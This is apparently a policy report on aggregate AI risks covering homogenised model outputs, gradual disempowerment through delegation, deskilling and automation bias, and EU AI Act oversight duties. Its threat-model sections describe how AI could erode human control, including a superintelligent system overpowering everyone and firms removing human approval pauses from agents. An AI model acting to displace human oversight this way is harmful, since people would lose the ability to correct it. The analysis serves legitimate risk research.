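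These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will have something in common. Even among answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so answering the same request doesn't fully explain their similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

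Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared people with language models in *We're Different, We're the Same*. They asked 102 people and a range of models to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a fork or a pair of trousers. The main comparison used seven models from different developers to avoid including closely related models.

| | Average originality of one respondent's answers | Average difference between respondents |
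|---|---|---|
| People | 0.696 | 0.738 |
| Language models | 0.711 | 0.459 |

Individually, the models were slightly more original than the people, but their answers differed much less from each other. Changing supplier would not have made the answers much more varied. In a test with more objects, the average difference was 0.445 between unrelated models and 0.441 between five versions of Meta's Llama. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may no longer hold. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests likely causes that still apply, including overlapping web training data and similar training and tuning methods.

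Schaeffer and colleagues found that better instructions reliably increased variety. Demanding bold and original answers in the prompt raised Wenger and Kenett's figure from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human one. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers kept converging, often on digital technology. Users would also have to know to ask for something unusual, and someone who sees only one answer has little reason to suspect that thousands of others have received nearly the same one.

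### Better stories that are more alike

When people use AI for ideas, some of this similarity carries over into their own work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one opening idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. A separate group of 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

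Access to five AI-generated ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%. The least creative writers gained most, and the most creative gained almost nothing. But stories by writers with access to AI were more similar to each other. The increase in similarity was 0.7 to 0.9 points on a 100-point scale, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories written without AI. The experiment used one model and very short stories, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it would be in published fiction.

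Both results can be true because readers rate one story at a time, while variety depends on all the stories together. Suppose 100 writers each have their own idea, and readers' ratings of the stories average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The best story will typically score about 7.5. Now suppose a chatbot supplies ten ideas instead, each used by ten writers, and these ideas are half a point better on average. The average rating rises to 5.5, but the best idea will typically score only about 7.0, and readers have ten different stories to choose from instead of 100.

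Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. A writer who gives up the chatbot loses half a point on average and adds only one story to the variety available, so each writer has a reason to keep using it. Someone who reads only one story also benefits from the chatbot. Readers who want to choose among many stories are worse off, as are publishers looking for an exceptional one. The loss is smaller than in this example if the best writers ignore the chatbot's ideas or change them beyond recognition.

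### Data that could settle the matter

To measure how chatbots influence political opinion, researchers would need to know how many people ask each chatbot about a coming vote, how its answers lean, and whether those people then vote differently. Researchers at the EU's Joint Research Centre have proposed counting a model's users, but this would supply only part of that information. Providers could supply much more when they release an update to a random group of users first. If outside auditors found that the old and new versions leaned differently on a ballot measure, a survey of both groups afterward could show whether they voted differently. Detecting a shift of 0.3 points would take 400,000 participants, far too many for most research teams but a small fraction of a large chatbot's users. Surveying the groups again months later would show whether the effect had faded, and asking about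 their other sources of information would show whether those had offset it.

To measure how chatbots affect writing across many users, researchers would need large dated collections of stories, essays and business plans from before and after chatbots became common, with records of who used which model. They would also have to compare drafts with what editors choose and people read. Readers may tire of a repeated plot, which would give writers a reason to look for a different one. An experiment that ends when the stories are finished cannot show whether this happens.

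## Gradual delegation of decisions across an economy

A voter who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure still makes the decision, but in other settings people hand over the decision itself. A manager might let software approve refunds, later let it set stock levels, and eventually let it choose suppliers. Each step can save money and break no law. Some researchers worry that if most organisations keep taking such steps, people could lose the ability to steer their economies and governments without anyone having chosen that result. They call this gradual disempowerment. Ithaca's travellers lost their railway in a similar way, through many separate decisions not to take the train.

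People can delegate decisions without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that they routinely do so while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Anyone who argues that gradual delegation could lead to this therefore has to explain why people could not reverse the delegation.

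### Five steps to gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with why institutions serve people. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, and a company needs staff who can strike or resign. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Norway's government has stayed accountable, but the country was already a democracy when it found oil.

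The next step is that competition rewards replacing people. Once AI does a job better or more cheaply, a firm that keeps people in the job loses business to one that doesn't. A made-up example shows how firms can then get stuck. A hundred firms use AI for some task, and each also keeps a team that could do it by hand. A firm without a team has to hire outsiders whenever its AI fails. As more firms disband their teams, fewer people learn the work, so both teams and outside help become more expensive:

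| Firms without a team | Yearly cost of keeping a team | Expected yearly loss without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0m | $0.5m |
| 50 | $2.0m | $1.25m |
| 100 | $3.0m | $2.0m |

At every stage a firm saves money by disbanding its team. But once all the firms have done so, each loses $2 million a year, compared with the $1 million it used to pay for a team. No firm can fix this alone, because a team would now cost it $3 million. If the losses rose faster than the cost of a team, however, only some firms would disband their teams.

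As institutions need people less, people's influence weakens in the economy, the state and culture. In the economy, people who lose their wages also lose spending power, so companies have less reason to make what they want. A state that taxes AI companies and uses AI for administration and policing can manage without the cooperation of most citizens. The argument about culture is less obvious. In the past, a set of ideas that stopped its followers from working or raising children tended to die out along with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this check disappears when machines do the work and also produce much of what people read and watch. (The effects on opinion and variety that researchers have measured so far are mostly modest.)

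These changes reinforce each other. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and on persuading the public. If they succeed, they replace more people and have more to spend, which further weakens voters' ability to resist.

In the last step, the loss becomes irreversible, and people may no longer control enough resources even to look after themselves. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

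Each of the five steps is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the conclusion would have about a 33% chance.

### Collapse after many smaller disruptions

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different gradual route to catastrophe, called accumulative risk. In this scenario, less severe disruptions build up and wear down society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. A society in good condition would survive the same event.

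Her scenario is set in 2040, when deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

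Kasirzadeh's scenario is in one respect the reverse of gradual disempowerment, because its institutions weaken until they break, whereas those Kulveit and colleagues describe may work better than ever but no longer serve people. Falling output would be a warning of the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but output could keep rising throughout gradual disempowerment.

Both accounts differ from the older picture of AI catastrophe, in which one superintelligent system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival and overpowers everyone. Developers could in principle prevent that catastrophe by finding the dangerous system and not building it. In the gradual accounts, the damage comes from many ordinary systems and the organisations that use them. Each system could do what its owner wants, so developers who tested them for rebellion would find none.

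To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but economies largely recovered from it, so it does little to support the claim that a collapse would be permanent. The trigger in her story is a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, which would be a disaster even for a resilient society. The story would illustrate her hypothesis better if something smaller set off the collapse.

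### How much work people hand over

Usage data bears on the claim that people are handing over more of their work. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user and the model work on it together. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 45% of conversations on Claude.ai as automation and 52% as augmentation. Automation had been ahead in the previous report. By February 2026 augmentation had reached 53%, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. (The 39% that the ECB's feature gave for August 2025 covers only the most hands-off kind of automation.)

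Businesses that build Claude into their software delegate more. Anthropic's September 2025 report found automation in 77% of such uses. That share had fallen sharply by February 2026, although PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows were classified. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* estimates that in 49% of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. This shows how widely use has spread, but most people in those jobs may still do the tasks themselves.

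The figures show a lot of delegation but no steady increase in it. They also count tasks without measuring how much authority is delegated. Asking Claude to reformat a spreadsheet and letting it decide which supplier to drop would both count as automation, but only the second matters much to the argument.

Work at Anthropic may be a guide to where delegation leads. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If that output more than doubled, they could not read all of it even if they did no other work.

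*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. Each pause gives a person a chance to say no, but a competitor could work faster by removing it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this pressure. So far, Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement. People there have moved into supervision and still make many of the decisions. But Anthropic sells the technology and adopted it unusually early, so other firms may not follow the same path.

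Individual users can also lose influence over their own decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might develop distorted beliefs, or make judgements and take actions that didn't reflect their own values. It found a severe risk of this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. It did not count taking a model's advice as a problem in itself. The study describes gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural condition, and predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone.

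### What happens to skills and judgement

A 2025 study of Polish endoscopists gives the best-known evidence that routine help from AI can weaken a skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, covers four centres that had introduced software to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It counts only examinations that doctors carried out without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

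The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It covers 19 doctors and one task, and it can't show whether the skill would return with practice. It is also far from showing that hospitals would stop serving patients. But it supports one step in the argument, that the ability to take a task back can weaken within months, even while the doctors are still examining patients every day.

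Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, raises doubts about human review as a safeguard. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced did so 80% and 20% of the time. A hospital could therefore keep a doctor in charge of every decision and still leave many of them to the software in practice. Real systems may make different errors from those in the study, and the results don't show that people would fail to notice a large change in how an institution treats them.

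### Whether firms could go back

Some firms have returned delegated work to people. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again because quality had suffered. Klarna could do this because many people still have customer service skills and new staff can learn them fairly quickly. A hospital that ran out of endoscopists would have to wait years for new ones.

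A fall in hiring may therefore be a better warning sign than layoffs. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Wilmers and colleagues likewise found that junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. Firms that stop training beginners can still return to manual work while their experts remain. But if 400 people in a profession of 10,000 retire each year and only 100 join, the profession shrinks to 7,000 in ten years without any layoffs.

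These reports come from a company that sells AI and from its customers. Fewer junior hires could also reflect interest rates or a weak market. A shrinking profession would matter to one industry, but it would not prove that people were losing control of the economy. The evidence lacks a systematic test of how well firms work when they switch their AI off.

### Owners, voters and officials

Tom Davidson, who researches AI and the concentration of power, gives the most detailed reply in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that people own the companies and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between them may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever is left. Officials would also keep their legal powers. Davidson finds it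 hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would all lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them.

Defenders of the original argument answer that people can keep legal power after losing real power. Britain still collects its taxes in the King's name, but the King has no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. Property rights also depend on a state willing to enforce them. People who live entirely on investments have nothing to fall back on if they lose them, whereas a worker who loses a lifetime's savings can still earn more.

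The example of the English monarchy only partly supports the gradual account. It shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but English kings lost much of that power through open conflict, which the gradual account leaves out. Parliament's side beheaded one king and drove another from the throne before later monarchs learned to give way.

Davidson agrees that most people could lose influence to a small group of owners and officials, but he doubts that this group would lose it too. He guesses that, if developers solve alignment (making AI do what people intend), the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The two sides are closer than they seem on this point, because it makes little practical difference to people outside the group whether those at the top are still in control.

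### AI that defends people's interests

People who fall behind for lack of skill or attention could use AI to catch up. Everyone might have a loyal AI representative that reads contracts, keeps up with new laws and argues on its owner's behalf. Davidson adds that handing decisions to AI with good aims could be an improvement, since human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI representatives for individuals. But in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) doubts that these are enough, because companies and states would have representatives too. When a person sues a large company today, the company can afford better lawyers, but both sides rely on human minds. With AI, the company could buy far more computing power than the individual and use a much more capable representative. Its AI systems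 could also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal representatives would each pursue a different one. Kulveit concludes that people also need a state that works to empower its citizens.

Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of how much better reasoning helps in a negotiation. If a competent AI representative can protect its owner's main interests even against a much cleverer opponent, giving everybody a basic one would do much to protect them. It also matters whom an AI serves. A government's AI that obeys the president personally could help to create a dictatorship, while one that serves the institution might leave officials approving whatever it proposes. Both could be called "aligned AI", so solving the technical problem of alignment would not determine who keeps control.

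### Whether institutions would adapt

Davidson also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. A sudden AI takeover might be over before anyone could act, whereas societies could study gradual disempowerment as it developed and use better AI to counter it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that both gradual accounts include only feedback loops that make matters worse, and that people in them slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In real societies, workers organise, voters change governments and some countries take a different path from their neighbours.

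The criticism is fair, and the new laws on rent-setting software are a small example of such a response. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies and AI-made media would also influence the voters and legislators who have to respond. The dispute is then about whether opposition grows faster than people lose the means to resist. Climate policy is a discouraging example, because governments have understood that gradual harm for decades and still act slowly. People may feel the loss of a job more directly than a change in the climate, though.

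Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology can do what people fear. That conflict could badly harm an economy even if it avoids gradual disempowerment.

### What could be seen early

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These figures would measure how much people had delegated, but they would also rise if people delegated a great deal and stayed in control.

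The step from delegating a task to being unable to take it back is more informative, and firms could observe it now. A bank could switch off its loan-assessment model for one afternoon a year, have staff decide the same kinds of cases, and record how long they took and how many mistakes they made. The Polish study made a similar comparison of doctors' unaided work before and after the software arrived. If results got worse each year, or the bank could no longer find enough people for the exercise, it would know that it was losing the ability to return to human decisions. Similar records would help test Kasirzadeh's account. If hospitals and power companies took longer each year to recover from minor faults of the same size, their resilience would be falling.

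Evidence on the other steps in the argument will probably come later. A government that raised a smaller share of its revenue from taxes on wages would depend less on its workers, but observers might need years to tell whether it had begun to neglect them.

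## What review of a single use can and cannot detect

The EU's AI Act will require firms to keep detailed records about each high-risk AI system. Legislators designed these records to show whether a single product is safe and fair. The records could also help detect aggregate risk, but only if someone can tell from them which products share a model and can compare what happened at different firms.

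### Six duties for high-risk systems

If a vendor (the provider) builds a credit-scoring tool on a foundation model and sells it to a bank (the deployer), six articles determine most of what the two have to write down.

| Duty | Who carries it out | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Vendor | The vendor's files, which authorities can request |
| Monitoring in use (26) | Bank | The vendor, and the authority if something goes wrong |
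| Fundamental rights impact assessment (27) | Bank | The authority |
| Registration (49) | Vendor, and any customers that are public bodies | An EU database, most of it public |
| Post-market monitoring (72) | Vendor | The vendor's files, which authorities can request |
| Serious incident reports (73) | Vendor | The authority, which notifies the European Commission |

"The authority" here is the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces most of the Act in each country.

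Under the risk management rules in Article 9, the vendor must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test the result. But the article covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving customers technical information. A vendor cannot stop rivals from using the same model by redesigning its own tool, so the risk that their tools fail together falls largely outside the article. The vendor's technical file must also describe any pre-trained systems from other companies and how the vendor used them. Each vendor should therefore have a record of the shared model, but none of these records lists the model's other customers.

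The vendor and its model supplier must also agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and added fines for breaking this rule. The agreement covers what the vendor needs to comply, which doesn't include the names of the supplier's other customers.

While the system is in use, the bank must follow the vendor's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor how the system performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An investigator would probably most want logs from several banks, because they could show whether the same applicants were rejected at every bank. But each bank keeps only its own logs, and if someone applies for one loan a year, the log of one application may be gone before they make the next.

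artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* requires an impact assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of AI systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that screens CVs with AI is normally exempt. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, who will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs.

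The European Commission opened a draft questionnaire for comment on 16 November 2026 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The draft follows the structure of Article 27, which doesn't mention the underlying model. A standard form would at least let an authority combine answers from many banks, though the answers may be poor. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically.

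The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what vendors must enter in the registration database, including the product's name, its purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, and the countries where it is available. The list has no field for the underlying model, so two tools built on the same model can look unrelated unless their vendors mention it in the description.

The register shows some shared use. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires public bodies to select the product they use and register that use, so anyone could count how many chose the same one. Private banks and employers do not register. Entries for policing and migration go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. A vendor that considers its product exempt from the high-risk rules still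 has to register it, but since July 2026 it no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the product.

**Post-market monitoring.** The vendor must collect data, much of it from customers, on how its product performs for as long as the product is in use. This is the most useful of the six duties for detecting coinciding errors, because a vendor with 30 banks as customers can see that all 30 had trouble in the same week. The vendor must also analyse, where relevant, how its system interacts with other AI systems, but it has no access to rival vendors' customers. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, but vendors need not use the template, so an authority may struggle to compare their plans.

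*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu generally gives a vendor 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, but ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious incident is a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrongly refused loan would not normally count unless the refusal was, for example, discriminatory, so a hundred banks could turn away the same creditworthy borrower without anyone having to file a report.

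The two-day deadline also applies to a "widespread infringement", a breach of the law that harms people's collective interests in several countries. This category comes closest to covering the total effect of many uses, but it requires unlawful conduct, so it excludes the many aggregate harms that arise from lawful uses alone.

National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, so the reports all reach one body. The reports have gaps, because firms that already report under equivalent EU rules need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under this article. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, and its notice, *AI Act* (2025), lists early detection of risks as one of the aims.

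### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus postponed Articles 9, 26 and 27 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending. For AI in regulated products, Articles 9 and 26 apply from 2 August 2028.

The amendment kept the original date of 2 August 2026 for the other three articles. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk also do not start until December 2027, so vendors can reasonably argue that there is nothing to register, monitor or report before then.

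Many older systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a vendor has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An authority that tried to count the lenders using a certain model in 2028 would therefore miss those with older tools. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to leave old designs alone, and it is unclear whether a new foundation model inside an old tool would end it. (The same doubt surrounds the Act's test for substantial modifications.)

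### New York City and Colorado

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people, or gives them high scores, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool, but doesn't have to file anything with the city.

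The law allows auditors to go beyond a single use by pooling data from several employers with the same tool. Pooling gives more reliable figures for small groups but does not reveal systemic exclusion. Suppose ten employers each select half of the men and half of the women who apply. The audit finds no disparity between the sexes whether the employers reject the same people or different ones. An auditor with the pooled records could easily check whether the same people were rejected, but the law does not require it.

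Colorado's 2024 law on AI in important decisions would have required yearly impact assessments. It would also have required a developer that learned its system had probably caused discrimination to tell the state's attorney general and every customer it knew of within 90 days. A fault that one employer found could then have led to a warning for the others using the same system.

The state postponed that law and in 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to warn other customers. It instead gives the person affected the right to notice, to an explanation of an unfavourable decision, and to a chance to correct wrong data or ask for human review. These rights may well help more people than unread assessments would. But each explanation covers only one decision, so an applicant would have to collect and compare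 several to suspect a common cause.

### Six mechanisms tested against the duties

The table applies the EU duties to the mechanisms of aggregate risk described in earlier sections.

| Mechanism | Do the high-risk duties apply? | What the records could show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinciding errors | Yes, in listed uses such as hiring and credit | Errors common to one vendor's customers | Errors shared across vendors, and who was rejected everywhere |
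| Upstream updates | Yes, if the product is high-risk | A drop in one product's performance | That other products changed on the same day |
| Common-vendor pricing | Not for rents, hotel rooms or fuel | Nothing, except in life and health insurance | The effect on competitors' prices |
| Financial herding | Not for trading | Nothing about trades | Which firms would sell together |
| Mass influence | Only if the system is intended to influence votes | Nothing about an ordinary chatbot's lean | The total shift in opinion |
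| Gradual delegation | In some listed uses | Who oversees each system | Whether anyone could still do the work without it |

The duties hardly apply to pricing, trading or chatbots, because the Act classifies systems by intended purpose, and its drafters were thinking mainly of harm to individuals when they listed the high-risk purposes. If a provider intended its chatbot as a general assistant, the chatbot is not a high-risk system, even if four million voters consult it before a referendum.

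Adding these uses to the list would be of limited help. A hotel would file an assessment of its own pricing tool, covering its own guests and room rates. The harm in the two-firm example came from the two prices moving together, and neither firm's assessment would include the other's price.

### Four obstacles

Missing information is the easiest obstacle to remove. Adding a field for the underlying model to the EU database would show when products that now look unrelated share a model. The Commission could add a similar question to the draft impact assessment, which is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Counting private deployers would be harder because no public list of them exists.

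An authority that has the information may still lack the legal power to act on it. Under Article 82 of the EU AI Act, an authority can demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. An authority might be able to use this power against a single vendor's tool that screened most of a country's job applicants, but not against rent-setting software or a trading model, which are not high-risk systems. Under the July 2026 amendments, information that the EU's AI Office collects through its new investigative powers may be used only for the Act's purposes, so a competition authority could not simply build a price-fixing case on it.

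The bank that files the assessment may also be unable to fix the problem. Suppose it learns that 60 of the country's 100 lenders depend on the same model. It can't repair the model or make the others switch. If it switches, it pays for the change, and the other 59 still share the model's errors. Its own customers may benefit, but most of the benefit goes to borrowers who now have one more independent lender to try. A duty to reduce its own risks gives the bank little reason to switch.

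The hardest cases are those with no single cause. In the example of hospitals that run short of radiologists, stopping any one hospital from using its software would make almost no difference. Article 82 is of little use because it concerns a particular system that presents a risk, and no single system does in this example. With better information, the authority could describe the problem accurately, but it would still have to decide which hospitals should change and on what grounds.

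### How compliance can make firms more alike

Review of single uses lowers each system's chance of failure. It does not directly address the correlation between failures, and could increase that correlation. A cautious bank will prefer a vendor whose paperwork is complete and whose product other banks have already accepted, and small vendors may find the cost of compliance too high. If many banks choose this way, they end up relying on fewer vendors.

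In the earlier example, each of a hundred lenders has a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure, and damage grows with the square of the number of failures in a year. We now assume that the lenders are spread evenly over 20 vendors, that a vendor's customers all fail together, and that different vendors fail independently. We then suppose that review halves each vendor's chance of failure.

| | Yearly chance that a given lender fails | Expected failures | Expected damage |
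|---|---|---|---|
| 20 vendors, no review | 1% | 1 | 5.95 |
| 20 vendors, with review | 0.5% | 0.5 | 2.74 |
| 5 vendors, with review | 0.5% | 0.5 | 10.2 |

If the number of vendors stays the same, review cuts expected damage by more than half. If the number falls to five, expected damage is higher than without review, although each lender's own file records an improvement. The break-even point is between eight and nine vendors. These figures depend on the assumption about damage. If damage instead grows in proportion to the number of failures, review halves it in both cases.

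Common standards may have a similar effect. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if the vendor follows the matching harmonised standards, so most vendors will probably follow them. If a standard leads vendors to run the same tests, their products could all share the flaws those tests miss. It is too early to check whether this happens. As of October 2026, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline listed only one published standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

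The prediction that review will reduce the number of vendors is also a guess, because the main duties have not started. Legislators have tried to limit the burden by letting smaller companies use simplified documentation, which should help some stay in the market. Good tests can also reduce correlation if they lead a foundation model's developer to correct an error that many products share.

### Combining the reports

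The best defence of these duties starts with the second row of the table. Systems that fail less often also fail together less often, unless something else changes. When harms merely add up, halving the harm from each use halves the total.

Authorities could also learn much more from the reports by reading them together. Suppose 12 vendors in eight countries report serious incidents with their credit tools within a fortnight. Each national authority sees one or two cases and treats them as faults in particular products. The Commission receives all 12 notifications and can ask the national authorities for the technical files. If 11 of the 12 tools use the same foundation model, the Commission has good reason to ask the model's developer what changed and to warn vendors that haven't had an incident yet.

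Some of the powers needed to review many uses together already exist. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises foundation models under separate rules. It also directly receives incident reports for some products that a company builds on its own model. Since the July 2026 amendments, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain machine-readable documents through the market surveillance authorities when their work requires it. An equality body could use this power to compare the files of many hiring tools. FRA has called for oversight authorities to get enough money, staff and technical support, and comparing thousands of files would require all three.

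But the match across 11 tools could also be misleading. If the model had 20% of the market, the chance of finding it in at least 11 of 12 unrelated incidents would be about one in five million. If it had 90% of the market, the chance would be about 66%, and the match would be no evidence of a common fault. To tell these cases apart, the Commission would need to know how many credit tools use the model without an incident, and none of the six duties produces that number.

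## The EU's systemic-risk rules for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which apply to the underlying model instead of the products built on it. These rules require developers of the most advanced models to assess "systemic risk". The Act ties that term to what a model can do, so it is unclear whether developers must also assess aggregate risk that comes only from how many people and firms depend on the model.

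### The definition in Article 3(65)

The table splits the definition into phrases and applies each one to the hundred lenders, assuming they all rely on one faulty foundation model.

| Phrase | What it requires | Would the lenders' shared fault qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" | The risk comes from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | Probably not, because a much weaker model could have the same fault |
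| "having a significant impact on the Union market" | A large economic effect in the EU | Yes, if the lenders are big enough |
| "due to their reach, or due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | The impact comes from wide use, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Yes |
| "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain" | The harm can pass from the model to the many products and firms that depend on it | Yes |

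Under the definition, almost any serious harm could count as an effect on society as a whole, but the risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. It mentions reach only as one reason why such a risk might affect the market. The wording is also odd for harms outside the economy, because read literally, it requires even damage to public health to have a significant impact on the EU market.

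The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, give more weight to a model's reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), collects the relevant passages. Under Recital 110, systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. Recital 111 treats a model as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Because of the "or", a model without high-impact capabilities would qualify if enough people used it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the law allows the Commission to take reach into account. But recitals only help courts to interpret EU law and cannot override its articles, so a provider that objected would have a strong argument from Article 3(65).

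### How a model comes under the rules

Under Article 51, a model falls under the systemic-risk rules if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, but can argue that the model lacks them despite the computing power used.

The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent "capabilities or an impact". Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider, including the model's size, training data and test results. The criteria also cover reach, including the number of registered end-users and the model's market impact, which the Commission must presume to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model, because the presumption covers only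 one criterion.

If the Commission designates a model without high-impact capabilities because 15,000 European businesses use it, the provider must assess the model's systemic risks. But Article 3(65) limits these to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider could argue that it has nothing to assess. A court might prefer a reading that gives the designation some purpose, but the text does not resolve the conflict.

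The number of business users is also only a rough measure of dependence on a model. Suppose a developer supplies its model to 12 vendors, each with 30 banks as customers. If the Commission counts only direct customers, the model has 12 business users, although 360 banks rely on it. Another model, used by 10,000 small firms to tidy up their emails, would meet the presumption.

### What a compute threshold catches

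Legislators chose training compute because it is easy to measure and used to be a good guide to ability. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for developers, wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the compute threshold might soon cover many models besides the most advanced. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Epoch AI researchers likewise conclude that regulators would have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold.

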